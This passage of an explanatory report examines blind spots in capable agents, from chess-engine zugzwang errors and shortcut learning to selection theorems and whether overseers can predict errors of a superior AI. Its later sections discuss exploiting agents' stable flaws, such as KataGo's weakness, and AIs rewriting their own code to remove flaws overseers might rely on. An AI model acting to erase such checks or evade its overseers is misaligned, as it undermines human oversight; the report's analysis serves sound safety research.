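Larger reductions miss more threats at a given depth, because the pass search stops before the threat appears. But they save so much time that the engine can look further ahead overall. By the time of the article, engines that used similar pruning had won every World Computer-Chess Championship since 1992.

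### Zugzwang and the price of repair

The assumption is false in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. In one pawn ending, a white pawn and a black pawn block each other, and each king stands next to both. Whoever moves first must leave their own pawn undefended, and loses it and the game. If it is White's turn, the engine lets White pass, finds that Black must now move and lose its pawn, and scores a lost position for White as a win.

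Programmers can describe this blind spot in advance. The shortcut exists only because computing time is limited, but more computing time won't correct its errors while the rule stays in place, because a deeper search also begins with the illegal pass.

The repair that takes the least computation is to switch the rule off when a side has only its king and pawns, since zugzwang is common there and rare in the middle of the game. This misses positions where a side has plenty of pieces but can't usefully move them. Uri Blass posted an extreme example in *fixing the null move search "bug"*, a 2014 thread on the chess programmers' forum TalkChess. White has a king and one pawn. Black has many pieces, so jammed together that only the queen can move, back and forth between two squares. White wins by advancing the pawn one square instead of two, later promoting it to a knight and giving mate on move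 15. Another programmer tried the position on GNU Chess 5.5, which solved it very quickly with a safeguard called verification and couldn't solve it without that safeguard.

When a pass succeeds in David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's version of verification, the engine shortens the remaining search by one ply and tries the real moves instead of stopping, using ordinary null-move pruning further down. If no real move reaches β although the pass did, the position must be zugzwang, and the engine searches it again at the original depth. At depth 10, this version searched 68% more positions than plain pruning with *R* = 3, but 23% fewer than with *R* = 2. It scored 68.5 points in 100 games against the *R* = 2 version. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu left pawn endings out of their test positions, so it probably solved most of the extra problems there by noticing threats rather than zugzwang.

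Later tests with far more games were less favourable. In *verified null move*, another TalkChess thread, a programmer posting as bob reported trying many settings on a computer cluster. None made his engine stronger, and the settings that hardly ever triggered a verification did the least harm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20130409-2129* (2013) reports a similar finding for the open-source engine Stockfish. Its developers raised the minimum depth for verification to 12 plies, after a limit of 10 had already seemed stronger than the old, lower one. Over 46,568 games, the 12-ply limit beat the 10-ply limit by 2.6 Elo points, give or take 2.0. A lead of 2.6 points on the Elo chess rating scale means an expected score of about 50.4%.

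So in games between engines, *q* in the inequality above is too small to justify even the little computation the repair takes. But *q* could be larger against some opponents. A third programmer in the thread, BubbaTough, pointed out that people who play "anti-computer" chess aim for positions with large locked pawn structures, where zugzwang matters even with many pieces on the board. He thought that tests between engines therefore underestimated the value of verification against people.

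Programmers also disagree about whether average strength is the right goal. In *Null-moves and zugzwang*, bob wanted only the highest Elo. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought it a serious issue if a program could never solve a simple position, even in unlimited time. He would give up five Elo points without hesitation to detect every zugzwang, but not 50. An overseer has reason to side with Romstad, because an opponent would look for a failure that persists however long the program searches.

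Chess programs still use the null-move shortcut despite decades of faster hardware. In July 2026 Stockfish's developers made it more aggressive in positions where one side is far ahead, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026). In the longer of two tests, the new version won 655 more games than it lost out of 205,800, a gain of about one Elo point. In Othello, zugzwang plays a bigger role than in chess, and programs either avoid null moves or use them differently, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

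### What experts fail to see

Human chess players also learn shortcuts from experience. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong players a position and asked for the quickest forced win. One win took five moves and used a famous pattern called smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. A less familiar win took three moves. The players quickly noticed the smothered mate, but many never found the shorter win. Players did much better on a version of the position in which smothered mate didn't work, so the three-move win was not simply too hard for them.

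In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that when the familiar solution was present, experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill. But this blind spot was smaller in stronger players.

In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), the same researchers tracked players' eyes and found that they kept looking at the parts of the board that fitted their first idea, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. If asked whether they had searched properly, they would have given a sincere but wrong answer. But Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it. The shortcut leads people to miss a better answer when they already have a good one, but it seems much less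 likely to make them overlook a disastrous mistake.

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe ran a similar test on radiologists. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* calls it perhaps the best known of its kind. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

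Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people without medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. The radiologists did slightly better, so the experiment doesn't show that expertise blinds people, though it is often cited as proof. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) provides better evidence. Robson and Tangen hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked professional analysts and novices to match prints. When the gorilla was large, the analysts missed it more often than the novices did. Robson and Tangen don't regard this as a flaw, because they think the analysts had learned to filter out whatever doesn't help to match prints, and the gorilla was largely irrelevant to that task.

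### Which features training neglects

Neural networks can also miss useful information once they have learned a rule that works. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a superficial regularity in its training data instead of the structure its developers intended it to learn, as with the classifier that mistook white dogs for cats. One cause is simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards simple rules.

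Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with pictures made of two halves, a handwritten digit and a photograph. Every picture in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every picture in the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and the trained networks were almost always right. When the researchers shuffled the digits at random, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance. Shuffling the photographs barely changed accuracy. The networks put almost all the weight on the digit, the simpler cue, whereas ridge regression would have split it between the two.

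The way networks are trained partly explains this. Each example changes a network's weights in proportion to the remaining error. For a standard classifier with two classes, that error is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start, *p* is about 0.5, and so is the error. Once the digit alone has raised *p* to 0.99, the error is 0.01, and the training signal for learning anything from the photograph is fifty times weaker. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same process in language models. A model that recognises a familiar phrase can often predict the next word from it, so its error drops even if it has learned nothing about the meaning.

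Training may not be the only cause of the bias towards shortcuts, so changing the training method might remove only part of it. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that networks already favour simple functions before training, when their weights are random. It also describes controlled experiments in which deeper networks relied on shortcuts more than shallow ones did.

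*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites recent work in which larger networks still often show a simplicity bias, and counts this as an advantage because it helps stop them from fitting noise. That agrees with the argument from variance. It is harder to say how strong the bias is in the largest systems. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that researchers had mostly measured it in small networks with simple inputs, and that large vision models are difficult to compare because training on huge datasets leaves them very similar.

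More data can replace a shortcut with a better rule, but only under certain conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to compress the training data. The total cost is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, plus the bits needed to record the data given that rule. A complex rule is worth its length once it has saved enough bits on the examples. Suppose the intended rule takes 10,000 bits more than the shortcut and is always right:

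| How often the shortcut is right in training | Examples needed before the intended rule is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 35,000 |
| 99.9% | about 877,000 |
| 100% | no number is enough |

In tests on partly artificial data, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. The theory also allows the opposite problem, in which the complex rule is the unreliable one and extra data leads the network to adopt it.

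The last row of the table describes Shah's pictures. A developer who wants a network to learn from the photographs has to add examples where the digit is misleading, which means the developer must already suspect the digit. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* describes a method that works without the developer suspecting a particular feature. It trains a small model briefly, finds the examples that the small model is slow to learn, and gives the full model more of them. This lowered the error on new text, but it can't help with Shah's pictures because the digit makes every one of them easy to learn.

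## What capable agents are proved to know and may fail to know

Shah's networks could ignore the photographs because the digit alone was enough to get every training example right. If some pictures had come without a digit, ignoring the photographs would have made the networks less accurate. Several results, called selection theorems, extend this point to agents that act in the world. An agent that performs well enough on a wide enough range of tasks must have learned certain information about its environment. The theorems also help locate blind spots, because an agent can remain ignorant of anything it doesn't need to know to perform well.

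Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, published in 1970, was an early attempt to prove what capable agents must know. People usually sum it up as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that even a rule that takes the same action in every state can qualify as a model under that theorem. Their stricter standard requires a model to predict what will happen next.

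### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. When the agent takes an action in some state, the environment moves to a new state with probability *P*. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It always sees which state it is in, and it never chooses at random.

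A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. It can also offer a choice between lists, such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest list. An agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. This limits regret on every goal separately, so good results on some goals can't make up for bad results on others.

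Anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

In the proof, the agent must try the same action in the same state 50 times, and its opening move commits it to one of two results: a particular transition happens at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. If the transition has a probability of 0.3, the median number of successes is 15. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 14 and "at most *k*" from 15 onwards. An observer who raises *k* by one each time sees the switch at 15 and divides by 50 to get 0.3. A less capable agent may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the estimate. Each attempt takes two steps and the opening move takes one, so the goal has a depth of 101.

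At depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the denominator in the formula is 100 × 0.9 = 90. For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.075. For one that happens one time in a thousand, the bound is smaller, about 0.0047, but that is nearly five times the transition's probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent may not have to learn some rare transitions at all.

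A one-in-a-thousand transition has about a 95% chance of never occurring in the 50 attempts, so "at most *k*" is the right choice for every *k*, as it would be if the transition were impossible. The same choice is right for any probability below about 1.4%. An agent could therefore answer all these questions perfectly while treating the transition as impossible.

It could not do so on every conceivable goal. Suppose the agent must either bring about the rare transition or do something that really is impossible. If it thinks both are impossible, it may pick the wrong one, in which case its failure rate on that goal will be 100%. The theorem's assumption covers such goals, although the proof never uses them. An agent would therefore have to know which transitions are possible to meet the assumption in full, but not to be good at ordinary goals.

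Longer goals force an agent to learn about rarer dangers. For example, a robot might be able to cross a river by a ferry that never fails or by a bridge that drops it in the water once in a thousand crossings. A robot that doesn't know about the danger has no reason to avoid the bridge. If it always takes the bridge, its failure rate is 0.001 on a goal with one crossing and about 0.095 on a goal with 100 crossings, both within the permitted rate of 0.1. It exceeds that limit only when a goal requires 106 crossings or more.

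Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth they tried, so none met the theorem's condition. The model they recovered from each agent's choices was still accurate on average, and it improved as agents learned to handle deeper goals. So an agent can have a largely accurate model of its environment and still fail completely on particular goals. It's unclear whether these failures are blind spots, because the experiment doesn't establish whether the failed goals had anything in common that a person could describe.

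The theorem shows that an agent "knows" its environment only in the sense that its choices contain enough information to reconstruct that environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An agent might also know more than its choices reveal, for instance if it has an accurate model but plans badly.

### How little a specialist needs

How much an agent must know depends on both the range and the depth of its goals. An agent that only pursues results it can get with its very next action needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could learn anything definite about these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chose perfectly.

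A specialist with one long-term purpose is in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing the best policy for a single reward function. If the observer starts with no idea which transition probabilities are likelier than others, the answer is exactly

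*n* × log₂ *m* bits,

where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. The reason is that there are *m*ⁿ possible policies, each of which is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which is best narrows the field by a factor of *m*ⁿ.

For an environment with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. A perfect specialist can therefore have a tiny fraction of the information that a generalist needs, and it may do badly if its goal changes. By this report's definition, that counts as a blind spot only if the new goal is one of the tasks on which people judge the system.

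### Average regret and wrong bets

Developers usually measure average performance, but low average regret is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on regret for every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves what follows from low average regret alone, even if the agent chooses at random and sees only part of its environment.

Nayebi reduces prediction to betting. A tester names a sequence of actions and an event, for instance braking twice and stopping before the line. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and then the actions take place. Let the likelier outcome have a probability of ½ + *m*, where *m* is the margin. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability *w*, its chance of winning is

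(1 − *w*)(½ + *m*) + *w*(½ − *m*) = ½ + *m* − 2*mw*.

An ideal agent would win with probability ½ + *m*. Nayebi measures regret as the share of this that the agent loses:

regret = 2*mw* / (½ + *m*) = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

The formula converts a limit on regret into a limit on wrong bets. The table does this for a regret of 0.05.

| Chance of the likelier outcome | Margin | Highest possible chance of a wrong bet |
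|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 5.6% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 15% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 27.5% |
| 51% | 0.01 | 100% |

In the last row, an agent that always bets wrong wins 49% of the time instead of 51%. Its regret is only about 0.04, which is within the limit.

A lot can be at stake even when the margin is small. Suppose one treatment saves 51% of patients and another saves 49%. An agent that always chose the worse treatment would have the same regret of 0.04, but over a million patients, 20,000 more would die than with the better treatment. An overseer who cares about the total should not treat low regret as proof that the remaining errors are harmless.

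The agent can also concentrate its errors in a rare class of bets, because Nayebi's condition applies only to the average over all bets. Suppose bets with a 75% favourite make up 7.5% of the total. An agent with no regret on the other bets can get every one of these wrong and still have an average regret of 0.05. If the outcomes are certain instead, it can get 5% of all bets wrong with the same average regret. Errors on bets that never come up in the tests don't add to the average. Nayebi states the general limit that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

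An agent can bet perfectly without knowing the exact probabilities. At even odds, it needs to know only which outcome is more likely, so it bets the same way whether that outcome has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi constructs two environments that differ in just this way, and the best bets in both are identical on every possible test. The difference matters when the odds are unequal. If a wrong bet loses five times as much as a right one gains, the agent should decline at 60% and accept at 90%.

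A tester can measure the agent's probabilities by having it choose between the bet and lotteries with different known odds. If the agent has no regret, ten evenly spaced lotteries are enough to estimate its probabilities to within about 0.05 on average. So what an overseer can conclude from good performance depends on the questions asked as well as the score.

### What an agent has to remember

In the first section, a delivery robot's sensors gave the same readings for wet and icy roads. The robot may still be able to tell them apart by remembering whether its wheels slipped at the last corner. Nayebi proves that agents with low enough regret must remember such differences.

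Suppose the robot has a 75% chance of stopping in time if its wheels gripped and a 25% chance if they slipped. If its memory treats the two histories alike, it must bet on stopping with the same probability, *x*, after both. It then makes the worse bet with probability 1 − *x* after gripping and *x* after slipping, which averages ½ whatever *x* is. At a margin of 0.25, this gives a regret of at least 0.33. If the robot's average regret over such pairs is 0.05, it can confuse the two histories in at most 15% of the tests.

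Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue goals instead of placing bets. An agent has to distinguish two hidden circumstances if they call for different actions in the same state and its loss of value, compared with the best possible policy, is less than

½ × (chance of reaching the state) × (discount for delay) × (value lost by the wrong action).

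Each factor can weaken the requirement. If good policies reach the state in one run out of a hundred, the agent's overall loss has to be a hundred times smaller before it needs to remember anything. The loss also has to be smaller if the mistake is minor, or if its effects lie far in the future and the agent values the future less. The agent never has to distinguish between circumstances that call for the same action. A robot that should brake early on both ice and spilled oil needn't remember which it has met, unless it gets a task that treats them differently, such as spreading salt on ice.

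Hidden information also limits the world-model theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin on every either-or goal, so its choices would provide no information. But the goals in the extended theorem still refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, if every state looks the same, an optimal agent has no need to know how the states change. A developer who can score only what the sensors record should therefore be careful about assuming that a high-scoring agent understands the underlying environment.

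### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

The results so far prove only that a capable agent could have a blind spot. Proving that it must have one takes a different argument, which is short.

For any computer program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit, we can build a sequence that it gets wrong every time. At each step, we run the program and write down the opposite of its prediction. The sequence is computable because this procedure is itself a program. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

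Consider a program that predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 on a tie.

| Digits so far | Prediction | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program mispredicts every digit of the simple repeating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Its regret is as large as possible, because another program could predict every digit correctly.

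A programmer can repair this by adding a rule that predicts continued alternation whenever there are at least two digits and they have alternated from the start. But the same construction defeats the new program with 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The repeated digits near the beginning permanently disable the new rule, and the old weakness returns. The same construction defeats any further repair.

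*Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. An ideal predictor escapes the argument by combining the forecasts of all computable predictors. Its total loss exceeds that of any one of them by no more than a constant. But this predictor is not computable, so nobody can build it.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that randomness doesn't help much either. If the program predicts at random, the builder of the sequence estimates how likely it is to predict each digit and writes down the less likely one. The program then does hardly better than tossing a coin.

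Legg's main result is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Running the predictor's own program and reversing each prediction generates a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. This takes only slightly more code than the predictor itself, so if the predictor were much simpler than *n*, the sequence's complexity would also be below *n*, and the predictor would have to learn a sequence it always gets wrong.

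Legg also shows that predictors only slightly more complex than *n* can reach this standard. More capable systems can therefore confine their guaranteed failures to more complex sequences, but no computable system can eliminate them. These failures are blind spots in the strictest sense of "must". The result requires that some possible environments depend on the agent's own program, which is not the case in noughts and crosses.

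### Who could build such a sequence

The argument may be irrelevant to ordinary tasks. The weather, for example, isn't produced by running a copy of the forecaster and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Legg gives some support to this view, since one simple predictor eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Given unlimited time, this predictor would fail only on sequences that are practically impossible to generate.

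Real predictors have limited time, though. To predict the 51st digit, Legg's program would run every program of up to 50 bits for 2^51 steps each, a total of about 5 × 10^30 steps. Predictors that people can actually run are easier to defeat, because an opponent with a copy of the system and comparable computing power could produce each new digit by running the predictor once and reversing its prediction.

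An overseer with less computing power than the model may be unable to work out the sequence in advance. Someone with a laptop can't do it if the model needs a data centre to produce each answer. The overseer can instead let the model give its prediction and then choose the opposite, which takes no computation. But this works only if the overseer decides the outcome, as in a game, and not if the outcome is something like whether a drug works.

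The construction also gives the overseer little idea of what the failures look like. "Whatever the program doesn't predict" describes the sequence correctly, but is no easier to use than the program itself. For the majority rule, the sequence happened to be alternating digits, a pattern anyone could recognise without running the program. A complex system's failures may not have such a simple description.

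Another theorem runs in the opposite direction and concerns observers weaker than the system. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a computable forecaster whose forecasts work like prices in a market. The traders in this market are programs that look for errors in the prices, and the forecaster takes more traders into account each day. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, the forecaster must learn any pattern that an efficient method can identify, because otherwise a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. An efficient method here is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

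This lends some support to the claim that a superintelligent agent would make no errors that people could predict. But the guarantee concerns the long run and sets no useful deadline, so a trader might profit from an error for a long time before the forecaster corrected it.

Legg shows that developers cannot prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to a certain complexity once that complexity reaches roughly 1,000 bits. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one and then output the predictor. The predictor would thus have a short description, which contradicts the result that powerful predictors are complex. Developers can still prove that a program makes no errors on a narrower task.

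### How far real environments meet the assumptions

The theorems allow a capable agent to still have blind spots in cases that are rare, cases where errors barely affect its performance, cases its tasks never test, and cases an opponent builds by studying it. Real environments probably allow more blind spots, because most of the theorems' assumptions don't hold there.

Even when an environment has finitely many states, checking every transition can be infeasible. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and checking each with 50 attempts takes about 100,000 different goals. Go also has finitely many positions, but about 10^172 of them, which is far too many to check this way. A tester has to sample, and a sample can easily miss a rare class of states. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use their method to extract an agent's world model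 and inspect it. That might reveal gaps, but the method rounds very small probabilities to zero, so it is least informative about rare transitions.

The argument that good performance requires knowledge of the environment also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. A robot can't attempt a transition 50 times if the first failure destroys it. So the argument is weakest for some of the dangers that an overseer most wants an agent to know about.

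Real environments also change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. An agent can succeed in a fixed environment while knowing less. For example, an agent that has always seen the barometer fall as rain arrives can plan well without knowing whether one causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with the barometer.

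In a game, the opponent's replies are part of the environment. KataGo had trained against copies of itself, so when it played Pelrine, the rules and board were the same but the transition probabilities were different.

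## Whether people can find errors in an agent that outperforms them

Pelrine would almost certainly lose an ordinary game against KataGo, but he could predict one of its mistakes before the first move. An overseer would like to do the same with any highly capable AI, but could not do it with what the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an efficient agent. Within some domain, such an agent never makes a real error that people can systematically predict.

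### Efficient agents and efficient markets

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, defines efficiency for both beliefs and actions. An agent's beliefs are efficient relative to a person if that person can't tell in which direction its estimates are wrong. Its actions are efficient if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy the person can think of.

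An efficient agent can still be wrong. For example, a superintelligence's estimate of how many hydrogen atoms a star contains could be far off. But people shouldn't expect to know beforehand that the estimate will be 10% too high, because the agent could follow any reasoning that led them to that conclusion and would then lower its estimate.

This can be made exact with a little probability theory. Let *X* be the unknown quantity, *I* everything the agent knows, and *H* everything people know, including the agent's estimate. Suppose *I* contains all of *H*, and the agent's estimate is the average value of *X* given *I*. Then

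average of (*X* − estimate), given *H*, = 0.

People who know only *H* have to average over everything else the agent might know. The agent's error averages zero in each of those cases, so it also averages zero overall. This result holds only if the agent knows everything relevant that people know and draws the right conclusions from it. KataGo met neither condition against Pelrine. He knew of a weakness that KataGo had no information about, and KataGo misjudged a board it had complete information about.

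Arbital's main analogy is with share prices. Large companies' shares do sometimes move by 10% in a month, but anyone who thinks they can reliably predict such moves from public information is mistaken. If they could, they would trade on the prediction, and the trading would move the price until the opportunity was gone. (The forecaster in *Logical Induction* corrects its errors by the same mechanism.)

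The mechanism works only when somebody can profit from correcting the error. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or drops another policy that investors had considered a mistake for years. The investors had priced the mistake in, but they couldn't profit from correcting it, so the company kept making it. Arbital concludes that companies are not efficient agents, even if the market for their shares is efficient.

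Chess programs are a closer comparison. Arbital advises ordinary players to treat a modern program as efficient relative to themselves, and so to assume that a strange move is a good one. But the page doesn't call chess programs efficient relative to all of humanity, and a companion page, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, says only that people can't detect systematic errors "without machine assistance". These qualifications are needed because programmers who would lose every game against a chess engine can still predict its errors in zugzwang.

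### The self-correction argument

A reader's comment on Arbital's page gives a short argument that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. It has two premises:

1. The AI is never knowingly biased, because it corrects any bias it knows of.
2. The AI is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, because a superintelligence is by definition better at such tasks.

If people could predict one of the AI's errors, then by the second premise the AI could predict it too, and by the first it would already have corrected it. So people can't predict any of its errors.

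The argument works only if the second premise means that the AI foresees every error that people foresee, which is a stronger claim than it seems to make. An AI that foresees 95% of its own errors is far better at the task than people who foresee only 10% of them, but the errors that people foresee may include some of the 5% that the AI misses. If "superintelligence" means an agent that foresees every error people do, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is then nearly part of the definition too. We don't know whether anyone will build such an agent.

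An agent may also not know about every error that people can see in it. It often checks its judgement with the same faculty that produced it, and it can sincerely believe that it has searched properly, as Bilalić's chess experts did. An outsider with different weaknesses can notice what such a check misses. But a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't have to rely on introspection. It could run copies of itself on millions of unusual cases, or train an opponent to beat it. The second premise is much more plausible for an agent that does this.

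The first premise is weaker, because correcting an error may do more harm than good. Stockfish's developers keep null-move pruning for this reason, although they know it fails in zugzwang. An AI with limited computing power could likewise keep a known bias, and people could then predict the error even though the AI could too. To correct a bias, the AI must also know how large it is and where it applies. That is easy for an estimate that is always 10% too high, but hard for Armstrong's imagined AI, whose bias varied from subject to subject.

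Another reader commented on the same page that efficiency mattered less than Yudkowsky supposed. Most arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways. According to this reader, when a system becomes smarter in every way, it gets harder for people to do anything useful, but neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind. Someone replied in defense of the concept that it quickly answers anyone who expects a very capable AI to overlook a strategy that a human can easily think of, but conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

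The objection matters to overseers because, if AI systems become dangerous well before they become efficient, there will be a period in which overseers need to control systems that still make predictable errors. Nobody can tell from a system's general capability alone that this period is over.

### Will agents remove their own flaws?

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would remove their own irrationalities. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, summarises the reasoning roughly as follows. An AI consists of code, so it can modify itself more easily than a person can. It also has an incentive to remove any flaw that others could exploit, so it will probably do so.

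An agent is exploitable, in the narrow sense used here, if the structure of its preferences would lead it to accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap any item for one it prefers. If it starts with C, it will pay to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. It then has C again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

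Bales doubts that capable agents will remove all flaws of this kind. Company boards face strong commercial pressure to decide well, yet many decide by majority vote, which can make the board's preferences cyclic even when each director's are consistent. If Alice ranks the options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, a majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. The flaw presumably persists because few people can exploit it or because voting has benefits that make up for it.

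The same trade-off applies to an AI. A flaw in its preferences does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Removing the flaw takes computation and effort that could instead go into, say, understanding financial markets better. Bales also raises the possibility that greater intelligence makes inconsistency more likely, because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep in order. Researchers have observed that many animals satisfy the axioms of rational choice more closely than humans do.

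One of Bales's points applies directly to self-improvement. Suppose the agent with circular preferences builds a successor that consistently prefers A to C. The successor will pay to trade C for A, but the original agent prefers C, so in its view the successor is paying to make things worse. An agent therefore doesn't always have a clear incentive to repair itself, even if it understands the flaw and can rewrite its code.

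Bales reaches a weaker conclusion than Omohundro, that development will push AI systems towards fewer exploitable flaws, especially in situations that they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. On this view, the flaws most likely to survive are in rare situations where nobody has yet tried to exploit them. The equation for average performance in the first section also leaves the most room for severe failures in these situations.

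KataGo's consistent preferences did not protect it, however. It always prefers winning to losing, so nobody could take money from it with circular trades. Its error is a wrong estimate of who is winning. Bales similarly argues that people usually exploit one another through false information, superior knowledge or power, not through inconsistent preferences.

### The Achilles heel hypothesis

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues against the assumption that people can't reliably outsmart a superintelligence. Casper's hypothesis is that even a highly successful agent can have a stable flaw in how it makes decisions, which leads it to make obviously bad choices when an adversary sets up the right situation. Such an Achilles heel has to meet four conditions:

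- Implantability: developers can introduce it by design or training.
- Stability: it stays in the system over time.
- Impairment: it causes failures in unusual situations.
- Subtlety: it does little or no harm in typical situations.

The first two conditions matter to an overseer who wants to rely on the flaw, and the last two closely match the definition of a blind spot. Casper surveys nine candidates, including indifference to being shut down. Most come from puzzles in decision theory.

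One possible blind spot affects agents that follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects. A predictor that has studied the agent and can foresee its choices offers it two closed boxes, A and B, and lets it take one. The predictor has already put a $1 debt in the box it expects the agent to take and $3 in the other.

The agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the predictor having expected A. Then

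expected gain from A = −1 × *p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3 − 4*p*,

expected gain from B = 3 × *p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1.

These add up to $2 whatever *p* is, so at least one box has an expected gain of $1 or more. The agent takes that box. The predictor foresaw this, so the agent loses $1. Over 100 rounds, the agent expects to win at least $100 but loses $100. An observer who knows which theory the agent follows can predict the loss without any experiments.

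The trap works only under certain conditions, though. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, the agent's true average result is 3 − 4*r* dollars a round, so the agent loses money on average only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. An agent that chooses by a coin toss whose outcome the predictor can't foresee wins $1 a round on average. The trap also requires the agent to compare playing with walking away when it picks a box. If the agent instead decides beforehand whether to enter the game, and knows how good the predictor is, it will conclude by causal reasoning that entering will lead to a loss.

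Casper argues that training matters too, because an agent that learns only from what actually happens tends towards a different theory from one that also learns from what would have happened. In this game, the first agent sees a loss every time and should learn to stop. The second also sees after every round that the other box held $3, so it might keep believing that a better choice would have paid.

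Stability is the most doubtful of the four conditions, as Casper acknowledges. A causal decision theorist that could rewrite its own code before meeting the predictor would do so, because this would cause it to do better. Most of these flaws would probably not carry over to new systems that the agent built, and an agent might correct some of its own flaws by reading about them. This concedes a good deal to Omohundro. The hypothesis still holds as a claim about what is possible, because capability alone doesn't guarantee that an agent has no such flaw.

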